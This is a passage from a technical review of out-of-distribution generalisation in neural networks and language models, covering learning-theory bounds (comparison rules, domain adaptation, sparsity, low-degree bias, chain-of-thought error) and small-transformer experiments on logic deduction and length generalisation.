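Every pair of equal numbers can occur in training, so the difficulty doesn't come from testing outside the training support. György and colleagues say that people nearly always blame poor coverage when learning fails, and they chose a distribution with the best coverage they could to show that poor coverage isn't the only cause. Yes and no answers are also about equally common. In a more extreme example, one rule always gives no and the other gives yes only when every digit is 0. With 40 digits, the learner needs on the order of a trillion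 random examples to tell them apart, close to the total number of inputs.

Still, the theorem applies only to whichever of the two tasks is harder for a given learner. A learner that chooses "at least" whenever the data fit both rules will be right from the start if that is the correct rule, and will fail only if the correct rule is "greater than". György and colleagues call this a weakness of their result, because in practice a learner only has to succeed at one task.

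### Learners with no preference

They extend the theorem by showing that common training procedures have no such preference to begin with. A learner is symmetric under a change if making that change to the training data changes the learned rule in the same way. For example, swapping yes and no in all the training examples makes a typical network learn to give the opposite answers. A transformer trained from random weights is also symmetric under exchanges of input symbols. If every 0 becomes a 1 and every 1 a 0, it learns the same task with the symbols exchanged.

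Together, these two changes turn one comparison rule into the other. Exchanging 0s and 1s reverses the order of the numbers. For example, 110 is greater than 011, but the exchange turns them into 001 and 100, and 001 is smaller than 100. "At least as large" therefore becomes "at most as large", and swapping yes and no turns that into "greater than".

A learner with both symmetries has the same chance of succeeding on each rule. With fewer than $2^{m-1}$ examples, it must fail on one of them with probability at least 1/4, so it must fail on the other with the same probability. György and colleagues prove this for symmetric learners in general and apply it to simple networks, for which exchanging the left and right numbers has the same effect as exchanging 0s and 1s. They add that a similar result holds for transformers.

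They see the theorem as a precise version of Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint that nothing in a general-purpose network's design ensures systematicity, although it applies to any symmetric learner and not only to networks. Because such a learner has no built-in biases, what it learns depends entirely on the data. A language model already trained on a great deal of text about arithmetic no longer treats 0 and 1 alike, so the theorem doesn't limit how quickly it could learn a comparison rule from further examples.

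### Choosing the examples

A teacher who knows the rule can teach it with far fewer examples than random sampling would need. György and colleagues consider the maximum-margin learner, which picks the linear classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. They prove that for any linear rule on binary inputs of $k$ digits, some set of at most $2k + 2$ examples, called a teaching set, leads this learner to exactly the right rule. For a pair of 20-digit binary numbers, $k = 40$, so 82 examples are enough.

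The proof relies on the fact that only the examples nearest the boundary affect its position. At most $k+1$ pairs of examples, each with one from either side, are enough to fix it. For the "at least" rule, the nearest examples on the yes side have two equal numbers, and the nearest on the no side have a right number that is larger by exactly one.

| Digits per number | Share of inputs with equal numbers | Random examples below which the lower limit applies | Chosen examples that suffice |
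|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 8 | 18 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 512 | 42 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 82 |
| 32 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 2.1 billion | 130 |

The teacher has to choose carefully even among the nearest examples, of which there are about two million for 20-digit numbers. When György and colleagues drew training examples at random from this group, the number the maximum-margin learner needed still grew exponentially with the number of digits. A teaching set also works only for the learner it was made for. György and colleagues expect the same few examples to work very poorly for an ordinary multi-layer network, and they warn that finding a smallest teaching set for a powerful learner may not be feasible.

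Neural networks can also learn exactly from a few chosen examples. Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025), in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, prove that a large enough group of two-layer networks can learn binary addition perfectly with high probability. The networks need only 40 training examples to learn to add two 10-digit binary numbers, although there are about a million possible pairs.

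Each of these examples teaches one small step, such as what to do with the two digits and the carry in a particular column, rather than showing a whole sum and its answer. The group of networks then applies the steps repeatedly until the sum is finished, rounding after each step to keep small errors from building up. The proof covers networks in the limit of infinite width, and the designers encoded the examples so that the steps don't interfere with one another. They could design such examples because they already knew how to add, but their result shows that the need for hundreds of thousands of examples comes partly from drawing them at random.

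### Good examples and slow training

Even an ideal teaching set helps only if the training procedure makes full use of it. Language models learn by gradient descent, which lowers the loss step by step. The loss is normally cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the model gives to the right answer. Earlier work showed that, for linear classifiers, gradient descent with this loss converges to the maximum-margin rule if some linear rule fits all the training data.

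György and colleagues simulated this process on the "at least" rule, with a small training set for which the maximum-margin rule is exactly right. The learner approached that rule so slowly that, long after the training loss had become small, its weights were still moving towards the values that make every answer correct. Larger steps might speed this up, but György and colleagues say it is not yet known whether they would work for large language models.

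With less suitable examples, more training can even make a model worse. György and colleagues cite an experiment in which Guy Van den Broeck set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved a logic problem perfectly. Further training on instances of the same problem could destroy that solution. Their explanation is that the loss depends on more than whether answers are right, so gradient descent can move away from a rule that makes no mistakes towards one that has a lower training loss but gets some other inputs wrong.

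This is an obstacle for one training method and one kind of loss. It explains how a network can fail to become exact even when its design allows an exact solution. However, the simulations used linear classifiers, so they don't show how long a transformer would take.

### Models with the same test loss

Reizinger and colleagues show that even reaching the lowest possible test loss doesn't determine how a language model behaves.

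Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a text $x$ in the training distribution and $q(x)$ the probability that the model gives it. The amount by which the model's expected test loss exceeds the lowest possible value is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Texts with $p(x) = 0$ contribute nothing to this sum. If a prompt can never occur in the training distribution, the loss is the same however the model continues it. Two models can then both have a perfect test loss and still respond to that prompt quite differently. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable, because even unlimited data would not single it out.

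To see what a network does with this freedom, Reizinger and colleagues trained small transformers on a made-up language. Each text in it is a row of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb or aaabbb, so the language obeys two rules:

- there are as many a's as b's;
- no a comes after a b.

The prompt abaa breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in training. But a model can still satisfy the first rule, for example by adding bb. The researchers tested all 256 possible prompts of eight letters. Only five of these can begin a text in the language (those with four to eight a's, followed by b's in any remaining places), and the other 251 are out of distribution.

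Over 20 training runs, the transformers completed an average of 43.7% of the OOD prompts with equal numbers of a's and b's. Individual runs ranged from 33.9% to 62.9%. An untrained network scored zero.

Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more kinds of model on data that also included completions of OOD prompts. These completions left the numbers unequal for one kind and made them equal for the other.

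| Training | Loss on ordinary texts | OOD prompts completed with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary texts only | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| Also unequal completions | 0.0223 | 0% |
| Also equal completions | 0.0199 | 83% |

The losses are close but not identical, and the models with the lowest loss also followed the rule most often, so the experiment alone can't exclude a weak link between loss and rule-following. The formula for the KL divergence does exclude a link when the loss is perfect. The two further kinds of model were trained on OOD prompts, so their scores show how much behaviour can vary between models with almost the same loss, but don't measure how well those models generalise to unfamiliar input.

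The loss did not reward the ordinary transformers for keeping the numbers equal after a start that broke a rule, so Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias. To look for that bias, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues trained five network designs on six such languages in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024). No design did best on all six, but transformers did best on the more complex ones, including the language with equal numbers of a's and b's.

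Transformers did poorly on a simpler language, in which every text starts with b and contains an even number of a's. When a prompt started with a instead of b, they made the number of a's even 44.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An LSTM, an older design that reads one letter at a time, did so 86.2% of the time. Yet the two designs had almost the same test loss, 0.277 for the transformers and 0.276 for the LSTM. The transformers' scores also varied widely across the five training runs.

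Mészáros and colleagues propose that a sensible learner should extend the simplest rules that fit its data. They found signs of this in the transformers trained on strings with equal numbers of a's and b's, which first learned to follow the easier of the two rules and only later learned to follow both.

### Prompts that are rare but possible

If every text has nonzero probability, as is nearly true of text from the internet, only one model has the perfect loss and the argument above no longer applies. Reizinger and colleagues therefore define a weaker property, ε-non-identifiability. An ability of a model $p$ is ε-non-identifiable if another model $q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \le \varepsilon$ lacks it, where $\varepsilon$ is very small.

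The task of comparing two binary numbers shows why such models exist. The numbers are equal in one in a million inputs, so a model's outputs on those inputs can change a lot while its average loss hardly changes. A test sample of ordinary size may contain no such inputs.

Reizinger and colleagues prove a result of this kind for in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without further training. For instance, after "Gandhi was Indian" and "Jefferson was American", the model should complete the next name with a nationality. They use a simplified mathematical model of text for which earlier work proved that a perfect language model will learn in context, given enough examples.

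They then construct a second model that is identical except on texts with exactly the format of such a prompt. On those texts, it gives the best answer and the runner-up almost the same probability, halfway between their original values, but with the runner-up slightly ahead. That can be a large change, but it hardly affects the average loss if such texts are rare. The probability of this exact format in ordinary text shrinks at least as fast as $c^n$, where $n is now the number of examples in the prompt and $c$ is a number below 1. The KL divergence between the two models shrinks with it. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, there are therefore two models whose expected losses differ by at most $\varepsilon$, but one answers a long enough prompt correctly and the other answers it incorrectly.

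Even two models that give the same answers to every prompt can differ in what they learn next. Reizinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers embedded a small transformer in a larger one without changing its output. Training the larger network in the usual way produced different weights but the same pretraining loss. After further training on a new task, the two models' accuracy differed by 10%.

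Reizinger and colleagues built the second model specifically for the proof, and they don't claim that ordinary training would produce it. They note that in practice even fairly small transformers learn in context, although their test loss is only close to the minimum. Their explanation is that inductive bias leads training to a model with this ability, out of the many with nearly the same loss. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on test loss alone, but it doesn't estimate how often a trained model will fail.

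## Proofs that generalisation outside the training distribution can succeed

Any proof of OOD generalisation needs an assumption beyond a low test loss. The oldest proofs assume that the training and test distributions are similar. Later ones assume that the correct rule is simple, or that a long problem breaks into familiar steps.

### Bounds based on the distance between distributions

Domain adaptation means training a system on one source of data for use on another. For example, a spam filter trained on existing users' email has to work for a new user who receives different messages. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for rules that give yes or no answers. Leaving out a term for sampling error, every rule $h$ in a chosen set satisfies

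$$R_Q(h) \le R_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(P,Q) + \lambda.$$

As before, $R_P(h)$ and $R_Q(h)$ are the rule's error rates in training and in the test. The divergence $d(P,Q)$ compares how often two rules from the set disagree on training inputs with how often they disagree on test inputs. It is twice the largest difference that any pair of rules produces, so it lies between 0 and 2. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of training and test error that a single rule in the set can achieve.

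The proof compares $h$ with the rule $h^*$ that achieves this lowest sum:

1. If $h$ is wrong on a test input, either $h^*$ is wrong there too or the two rules disagree. The test error of $h$ is therefore at most the test error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which they disagree in the test.
2. By the definition of the divergence, they disagree at most $\tfrac12 d(P,Q)$ more often in the test than in training.
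3. Whenever they disagree on a training input, one of them is wrong. Their rate of disagreement in training is therefore at most the sum of their training errors.
4. Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of $h^*$ sum to $\lambda$.

The divergence doesn't depend on the correct answers, so researchers can estimate it from unlabelled examples. They train a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and the better it does, the further apart the distributions are. Estimating $\lambda$ is harder, because it requires correct answers for test inputs.

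In practice, the bound often allows an error rate close to 100% or even above 100%. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues trained a program on financial news to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, then tested it on biomedical abstracts. They tried three ways of describing each word to the program.

| Description of each word | Estimated distance (maximum 2) | Errors on biomedical text |
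|---|---|---|
| All 3 million original features | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| 200 random combinations of features | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| 200 combinations that link words used alike in both kinds of text | 0.211 | 21.6% |

With the original features, half the distance is about 0.90, so the 2010 bound would allow an error rate of at least 90%, whereas the actual rate was 25.3%. The comparison is only approximate, because the bound applies to yes-or-no answers and the program chose among more than two labels. The random combinations made the two kinds of text hard to tell apart, but also removed information the program needed. A small distance therefore helps only if the training error is also small.

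The 2010 study had the same problem with product reviews. For programs trained on reviews of books or DVDs and tested on reviews of clothing, the distance term alone was well above 1/2, so the bound on the error rate was higher than the error rate of random guessing. The bound was still useful for ranking the sources, because programs trained on more distant sources made more errors.

Assuming covariate shift, where the correct rule stays the same, is not enough to guarantee success. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) considered two further assumptions, that the training and test input distributions are similar and that some rule in the set has a low error on both. They proved that covariate shift with only one of these assumptions cannot guarantee success for any learner that sees no labelled test examples. They also described pairs of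 tasks that the learner cannot tell apart, where importance weighting greatly improves the result on one task and badly damages it on the other.

Even under strong assumptions, a learner can need a great many examples. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that the total number needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. But in some settings, most of these examples can be unlabelled test inputs, which are often easy to collect.

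### Sparse rules and the red pixel

The divergence can be at its maximum even when nobody expects a system to fail. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures whose top-left pixel is always red, and then receives a picture where that pixel is yellow. One rule that fits the training data always labels the animal correctly. Another labels it correctly when the pixel is red but swaps the two labels when it is yellow. The rules agree on every training picture and disagree on every yellow-pixel picture, so the divergence is 2 and the domain adaptation bound guarantees nothing.

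The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed this problem in 1946 with an invented colour word. In Aaronson and colleagues' version, "grue" means green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter, and "bleen" means blue until that date and green thereafter. Every green emerald observed so far is also grue, so the evidence fits "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green". One can object that "grue" is needlessly complicated, but Goodman answered that people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" complicated, because they would have to define it as grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter.

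Aaronson and colleagues reply that experience comes divided into features, such as separate visual and auditory channels, and that learners should prefer rules that use few of them. They illustrate this with two features, the date and whether a stone is an emerald or a sapphire. The rule "emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" uses only the type of stone, while the grue rule also uses the date.

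Their theorem applies to $k$-sparse rules, which use at most $k$ of the $n$ available features. Suppose the correct rule $f$ is $k$-sparse and the learner returns a $k$-sparse rule $h$ that makes no mistakes on $m$ random training examples. If

$$m \ge C\,\frac{d + k\log n}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the rule $h$ has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on every test distribution that matches the training distribution on the features used by $f$ or $h$. Here $C$ is a constant and $d$ is the VC dimension of the rules available once the $k$ features are fixed.

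The term $k\log n$ arises because the learner doesn't know in advance which features matter, and it grows slowly with $n$. With ten relevant features, increasing the number of available features from a thousand to a million only doubles the term, from about 69 to about 138.

The proof adds one step to the classical bound. Whether $h$ and $f$ disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If those features have the same joint distribution in training and in the test, $h$ and $f$ disagree equally often in both. The other features can change in any way, even to values that never occurred in training.

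The two distributions must match on the features that $h$ uses. A rule that swaps cats and dogs when the corner pixel is yellow uses that pixel, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it. The theorem also doesn't show that a learner will avoid such a rule. If recognising the animal takes 500 pixels, a limit of 500 features excludes the swap, but a limit of 501 allows it. Recognising an animal probably takes most of the picture, so the two distributions would have to match on nearly everything.

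Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version for distributions that match only approximately. Suppose every combination of relevant feature values that is reasonably common in the test is at least a tenth as common in training. The learner then needs about ten times as many examples. But the result gives no guarantee if a relevant feature takes a value in the test that it never had in training. If each digit counts as a feature, the result therefore does not cover an adder trained on five-digit sums and tested on six-digit ones.

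The theorem also doesn't settle which features are basic, which was Goodman's point. Suppose the two features were the date and a marker for emeralds before 2030 and sapphires afterwards. The grue rule would then need only the marker, while the green rule would need both features.

An extension to subspaces makes the choice of features less important. It covers rules that depend on $k$ weighted sums of the features, and requires the distributions to match on the sums that $f$ or $h$ uses. The result then holds however one mixes the features linearly, as the first layer of a network does. The extension doesn't rule out Goodman's marker, because no weighted sum of date and stone type gives a marker that switches in 2030. It also requires more data, because the bound on the VC dimension grows in proportion to $n$ instead of $\log n$ for a broad family of rules that includes common neural networks.

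To see whether sparsity helps in practice, Aaronson and colleagues trained linear classifiers on census data from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They tested the classifiers on people in Texas. A penalty on the weights controlled how many of the 711 data columns each classifier used.

| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on other Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
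|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Adding columns beyond about the first hundred hardly changed the results in California but made those in Texas worse. A test on Californians alone would not have revealed the problem. Aaronson and colleagues present this pattern as an association, not as a check of their theorem. They measured how much each column changed between the states, but not how the columns changed together, and nobody knows which columns the true rule uses.

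The sparsity assumption doesn't fit language models well. A transformer can use every word in its prompt, and ordinary training doesn't limit how many features affect its answer. Aaronson and colleagues also leave open how an algorithm could find the relevant subspace, so the theorem doesn't explain why gradient descent would find a sparse rule.

### Networks that prefer low-degree rules

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at the bias they had found in their small version of Pointer Value Retrieval. The network tended to learn formulas that multiply as few variables together as possible. Their inputs are again rows of +1s and −1s. They assume that the network has learned the right answer to every input in one region and has been trained on nothing outside it.

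Any rule on such inputs can be written as a sum of products of variables. Its degree is the number of variables in the longest product. For example, suppose $x_1$ is +1 in every training example:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | In training? | Rule $x_2$ gives | Rule $x_1x_2$ gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | no | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | −1 | +1 |

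Both rules fit the training data perfectly. A learner that prefers low-degree rules picks $x_2$, which has degree 1, over $x_1x_2$, which has degree 2. This choice is right everywhere if the correct rule is $x_2$, but if the correct rule is $x_1x_2$, it is wrong on every input with $x_1 = -1$, and no amount of data with $x_1 = +1$ would reveal the mistake. The picture example has the same structure, with $x_2$ as the animal and $x_1$ as the pixel.

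In the earlier study, Abbe and colleagues found that when training holds one variable fixed, the error of a low-degree learner depends on that variable's Boolean influence. This is the share of inputs on which flipping the variable changes the correct answer. For example, the influence of $x_1$ is 0 if the correct rule is $x_2$ and 1 if it is $x_1x_2$.

In a more realistic example from the 2024 study, a network has to learn which way three voters decide by majority, but the first two never both vote −1 in training. The majority can be written as

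$$\tfrac12(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_1x_2x_3),$$

which has degree 3. On the votes that occur in training, it equals

$$\tfrac12(x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3 - x_1x_3 - x_2x_3),$$

which has only degree 2. If the first two voters now vote −1 and the third votes +1, the correct result is −1 but the second formula gives +1.

Abbe and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, three simple kinds of model learn the lowest-degree rule. Two are linear networks, and the third trains only the last layer of a network whose other weights are random. For transformers, the evidence is experimental. Transformers that read the whole input at once showed this tendency, but it could weaken or disappear in those where each symbol has access only to earlier ones, as in most language models. Very large training steps could also weaken it.

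A different bias can change the result. Suppose the learner knows that the order of $x_1$ and $x_2$ doesn't matter. Then (−1, +1) must have the same answer as (+1, −1), which was −1 in training. This rules out $x_2$, but the answer to (−1, −1) is still open. Abbe and colleagues had some success correcting the low-degree bias by rewarding networks for respecting such symmetries. To use this method, someone must know a symmetry of the correct rule beforehand.

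### New tasks made of familiar operations

Other proofs assume that each step of a long problem is familiar on its own. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers tasks with $T$ steps and a choice of $D$ operations at each step, which makes $D^T$ possible tasks. One task might be to translate "butterfly" into French, the result into German, and that result back into French. With ten translations and a choice of four languages for each, there are about a million such tasks.

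They prove that some learner can master all $D^T$ tasks after training on $D\ln(100DT)$ of them, chosen at random. For the million chains of translations, this is 34 tasks.

The number is small because the learner needs to see each operation only once at each step. A random task has a given operation at a given step with probability $1/D$, so the chance that $D\ln(100DT)$ random tasks all lack it is at most $1/(100DT)$. There are $DT$ combinations of operation and step, so the chance that any of them is missing is at most 1%. The learner then uses a modest number of worked examples from a new task to identify its operation at each step. The whole procedure succeeds with probability at least 98%.

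The theorem assumes that the learner sees the result of every step, that it has unlimited examples of each training task, and that different operations give detectably different results. The learner in the proof is a statistical procedure designed for the purpose, not a neural network.

Abedsoltan and colleagues used parity tasks to test whether a transformer could do the same. The input is a row of bits, and each task has its own secret positions. The answer is 1 if an odd number of those positions contain a 1, and 0 otherwise. In its chain of thought, the network writes the running answer after each secret position. If the secret positions are 1, 2 and 4, the row 01000 gives 0, 1, 1. The network has to infer the positions from worked examples in its prompt.

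With 15 bits and seven secret positions, there are 6,435 tasks. A transformer trained on about 122 of them scored above 95% on the others. The theorem's formula predicts 139 training tasks for this case, close to the number the transformer needed. In a version with three secret positions, a simple classifier could read those positions from the network's internal values with 91% to 100% accuracy, which suggests that the network was identifying each operation before applying it.

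Even on a small version with 45 tasks, transformers without a chain of thought scored only slightly above chance on new tasks, however many they had trained on. The theorem does not reduce the number of training tasks needed in this case, because a network trained only on final answers has to learn each task separately, as a single operation.

In a further test with ten bits and three secret positions, the researchers deliberately chose which tasks to leave out of training. When they removed every task that included both positions 4 and 6, the network scored 96.2% on the missing tasks. When they removed every task whose second secret position was 5, it scored 45.6%, about chance level. The training data still contained tasks with 5 as the first or third position, but the network didn't generalise from these to tasks with 5 as the second. A random choice of training tasks would rarely leave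 such a gap.

Language models partly fit these assumptions. Their chains of thought show intermediate results, and pretraining covers many simple operations. But nobody chose their training tasks at random from a known list, so the training data may lack a particular operation in a particular place. The parity experiment shows that one such gap can cause failure even when the training data includes most of the possible tasks.

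### Errors along a chain of thought

Even if a model knows every operation, it may carry some of them out wrongly. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, bound the loss on a complete task in terms of the loss on its single steps. They assume that the model has trained on each kind of step but never on the full chain. If a chain has $T$ steps and each step consists of $b$ tokens (words or fragments of words), then

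$$R_{\text{final}} \le \frac{B\,b}{\ln 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i.$$

$R_i$ is the average loss on step $i$ when everything before it is correct, and $B$ is the largest loss that a single token can have. The argument runs as follows:

1. If the final answer is wrong, some step in the chain was the first to go wrong. Up to that point, the model was working from correct text.
2. At that step, the model chose a wrong token over the right one, so it gave the right one a probability of at most 1/2. The loss on that token is then at least $\ln 2$, and the average loss over the step's $b$ tokens is at least $(\ln 2)/b$.
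3. A model with a low average loss on a step can therefore rarely go wrong there. The probability of an error at step $i$ is at most $R_i$ divided by $(\ln 2)/b$.
4. Adding up these probabilities over all steps limits how often the final answer can be wrong, and each wrong answer costs at most $B$.

The same reasoning applies to plain error rates. If each step fails at most one time in a thousand, a 50-step chain fails at most 5% of the time. At 1,000 steps the bound reaches 100%, so it no longer limits the error rate, although about 37% of such chains would still be correct if the errors were independent. Liang and colleagues describe tasks in which the errors do add up in this way, so the general bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

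Learning from a limited sample adds a term of order $b\sqrt{T/m}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples for each step. This term grows with the square root of $T$ because the same model learns from the examples of all the steps together. Treating each step separately would make it grow in proportion to $T$.

The bound requires the text at each point to contain everything needed for the next step. Liang and colleagues tested this by training a language model, Qwen3-4B, to transform rows of symbols through operations such as reversal and rotation. At each step, the model normally copied out the current row and the operations still to come. When the researchers removed this record, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85.4% to 67.6%.

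The steps in the test must also follow the same distribution as those in training. When trained only on single steps, the model solved 91.8% of three-step problems but 22.3% of nine-step problems. If each step were equally likely to fail in both, it would have solved about 77% of the nine-step problems. It probably did worse because a list of nine remaining operations was unlike the training inputs, so the individual steps were no longer in-distribution.

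Liang and colleagues give a version of the bound for such cases, with an extra term for each step. This term is the largest difference in loss between training steps and test steps across all available models. As in the domain adaptation bounds, using the worst case over all models can make the bound too loose to guarantee anything useful.

Language models write out intermediate results, but they don't always record everything relevant, and the distribution of steps in their training data is unknown. The theory also excludes reinforcement learning and searching among several chains, both of which are common in reasoning models.

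### Building up from short problems to long ones

A learner can also break up long problems itself. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, study this for semiautomata, simple machines that use one fixed rule to compute each new state from the current state and the next input symbol. On a clock, for example, the state is the hour and each symbol is a number of hours to add. The learner has to predict the state after $T$ steps.

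In their first setting, the learner can request the correct state at any point of a problem, and each answer counts as one query. Learning from full chains of thought requires a number of queries that grows at least linearly with $T$. Rajaraman and colleagues give a method that needs about $2^{\sqrt{\log_2 T}}$ queries, ignoring factors in the exponent that grow slowly with $T$ and other factors that depend on the rule and the required accuracy. For $T = 65{,}536$, this expression equals 16.

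The method cuts long problems into short ones, learns to solve those, and chains the solutions together. Chaining ten solvers can multiply the error rate by ten, so the solvers for short problems have to be very accurate. The method therefore uses boosting, which trains several weak solvers, each focused on the mistakes of the earlier ones, and combines their answers by vote. It repeats the process at several lengths, starting with single steps.

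The second setting resembles the reinforcement learning used for reasoning models. The learner starts with a pretrained model that can solve blocks of $B$ steps with reasonable probability, and a verifier that checks whether a guessed state is correct. Suppose the model gets a ten-step block right half the time, and its successes are independent. It would get all 100 blocks of a 1,000-step problem right about once in $10^{30}$ attempts, so rewarding only complete solutions would almost never produce a reward. If the verifier can check the state at the end of each block, the model needs about two attempts per block, or about 200 in all.

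Rajaraman and colleagues prove that a curriculum can use this block-by-block feedback to train a model that is accurate at the full length. The number of calls to the verifier grows in proportion to the number of blocks, whereas direct training would have to overcome a success rate that shrinks exponentially. The pretrained model cannot solve the long problems, but they are within the learner's training distribution, because it practises on problems from the same distribution as the final test. The proof therefore shows that further training can extend an ability, and it gives no guarantee for a model without that training.

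Rajaraman and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong. They assume that the current state and symbol fully determine the next state. This excludes transformers that attend to everything they have written, but it allows models with a fixed attention window, because a state can represent a whole block of text. They also assume that the verifier can check intermediate states. This is realistic for arithmetic and for running a program, where a computer can calculate any intermediate result, but much less realistic when only the final answer can be checked.

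## Small models tested on longer and differently generated problems

Proofs like these apply only to learners that meet their assumptions. To find out what an actual network learns, researchers can train a small one from scratch on problems they generate themselves, then test it on problems generated differently. Because they control the training data, they know exactly what lies outside the training distribution.

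### One logic task, two ways of generating problems

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, tested logical deduction in this way. Each problem lists facts and if-then rules about a person and asks whether another statement follows. György and colleagues, who later repeated the experiment, give a short example:

- Rules: if wrong and frail, then impartial; if frail, then grumpy.
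- Fact: frail.
- Query: grumpy?

A method called forward chaining solves every problem of this kind. It looks for rules whose conditions are all known facts, adds their conclusions to the facts, and repeats:

1. The first rule needs both "wrong" and "frail". Only "frail" is known, so the rule doesn't apply.
2. The second rule needs only "frail", so "grumpy" becomes a fact.
3. The query is now among the facts, so the answer is yes.

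If the query were "impartial", the answer would be no, because nothing establishes "wrong". The adjectives are only labels, so knowing what they mean doesn't help.

Zhang and colleagues generated problems with up to 30 adjectives, 120 rules and six steps of deduction, using two methods. The rule-priority method picks facts and rules at random and then works out which statements follow. The label-priority method decides at random which statements are true and then picks facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce every possible problem, so the two distributions have the same support and differ only in how often each problem comes up.

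The network was BERT, a transformer that reads the whole input at once. György and colleagues say it was trained from scratch. It answered without writing any intermediate steps.

| Trained on | Tested on | No steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
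| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

The network was large enough to do better. Zhang and colleagues set BERT's parameters by hand so that each layer carried out one step of forward chaining. This version solved every problem of up to ten steps, but training didn't find those parameters. Training on both kinds of problem gave high scores on both, but accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2% when the researchers adjusted the label-priority method to allow more alternative proofs.

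One of the shortcuts was the number of rules. An extra rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so the answer is yes more often in problems with more rules. Among rule-priority problems with 80 rules, 92.7% of the answers were yes. Zhang and colleagues built a new training set in which the number of rules, up to 80, gave no clue to the answer. Accuracy on six-step label-priority problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%, so the network had been using this shortcut. The number of facts and the average length of the rules also give clues to the answer. Removing several clues at once soon becomes impractical, because balancing just one combination of three would have required generating at least 56 times as many problems.

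György and colleagues trained a ten-layer transformer on rule-priority problems, with and without written steps. With steps, the training text for the example above lists the fact "frail", the rule that applies and the new fact "grumpy" before the answer. The network trained with steps scored 100% on rule-priority problems and 99.9% on label-priority problems, far better than the same design without steps. It only had to learn to apply one rule at a time, whereas a network that answers directly has to fit the whole deduction into a single pass through its layers.

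The problems were smaller than in the first study, with at most 20 adjectives and 40 rules, and the network trained on a continuous supply of new problems. The two studies' scores are therefore not directly comparable, but comparing results with and without steps is fair. György and colleagues stress that 99.9% still falls short of exact learning. They also had to know the right algorithm to write out its steps.

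In the original experiment, one network trained on one dataset learned a shortcut, even though the data could include every possible problem. This doesn't show that a much larger model would do the same when trained on varied text, where the number of rules may be a far less reliable clue.

### Why longer problems cause trouble

In the logic experiments, the test problems needed no more steps than the training problems. When test problems are longer, accuracy falls much more on some tasks than on others. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained standard transformers from scratch on seven tasks. A network trained to write out counts of up to 50 numbers was nearly perfect on counts of 100. Networks also did well at sorting, finding the most common symbol and copying a row of distinct symbols when inputs were longer than in training. But on addition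 and parity (whether a row of bits has an odd or even number of 1s), networks did no better than chance once the input was five symbols longer than in training.

Copying shows why position matters. A network copying the row "a c d b" that has just written c can find c in the original and write the symbol after it. This works at any length if no symbol repeats. In "a b a a b", however, the symbol after a is sometimes b and sometimes a, so the network has to track its position in the row. Longer rows contain positions it never learned to handle, and Zhou and colleagues found that copying failed on these rows.

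Parity is difficult because the obvious method updates a running answer at every bit. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in a single pass it can make only a limited number of successive updates, however long the row is. Addition combines both difficulties, because the network has to match digits of the same place value and work out carries that come from the right, although it normally writes the answer from the left. In 381 + 619 = 1,000, the first digit of the answer depends on a carry through every column.

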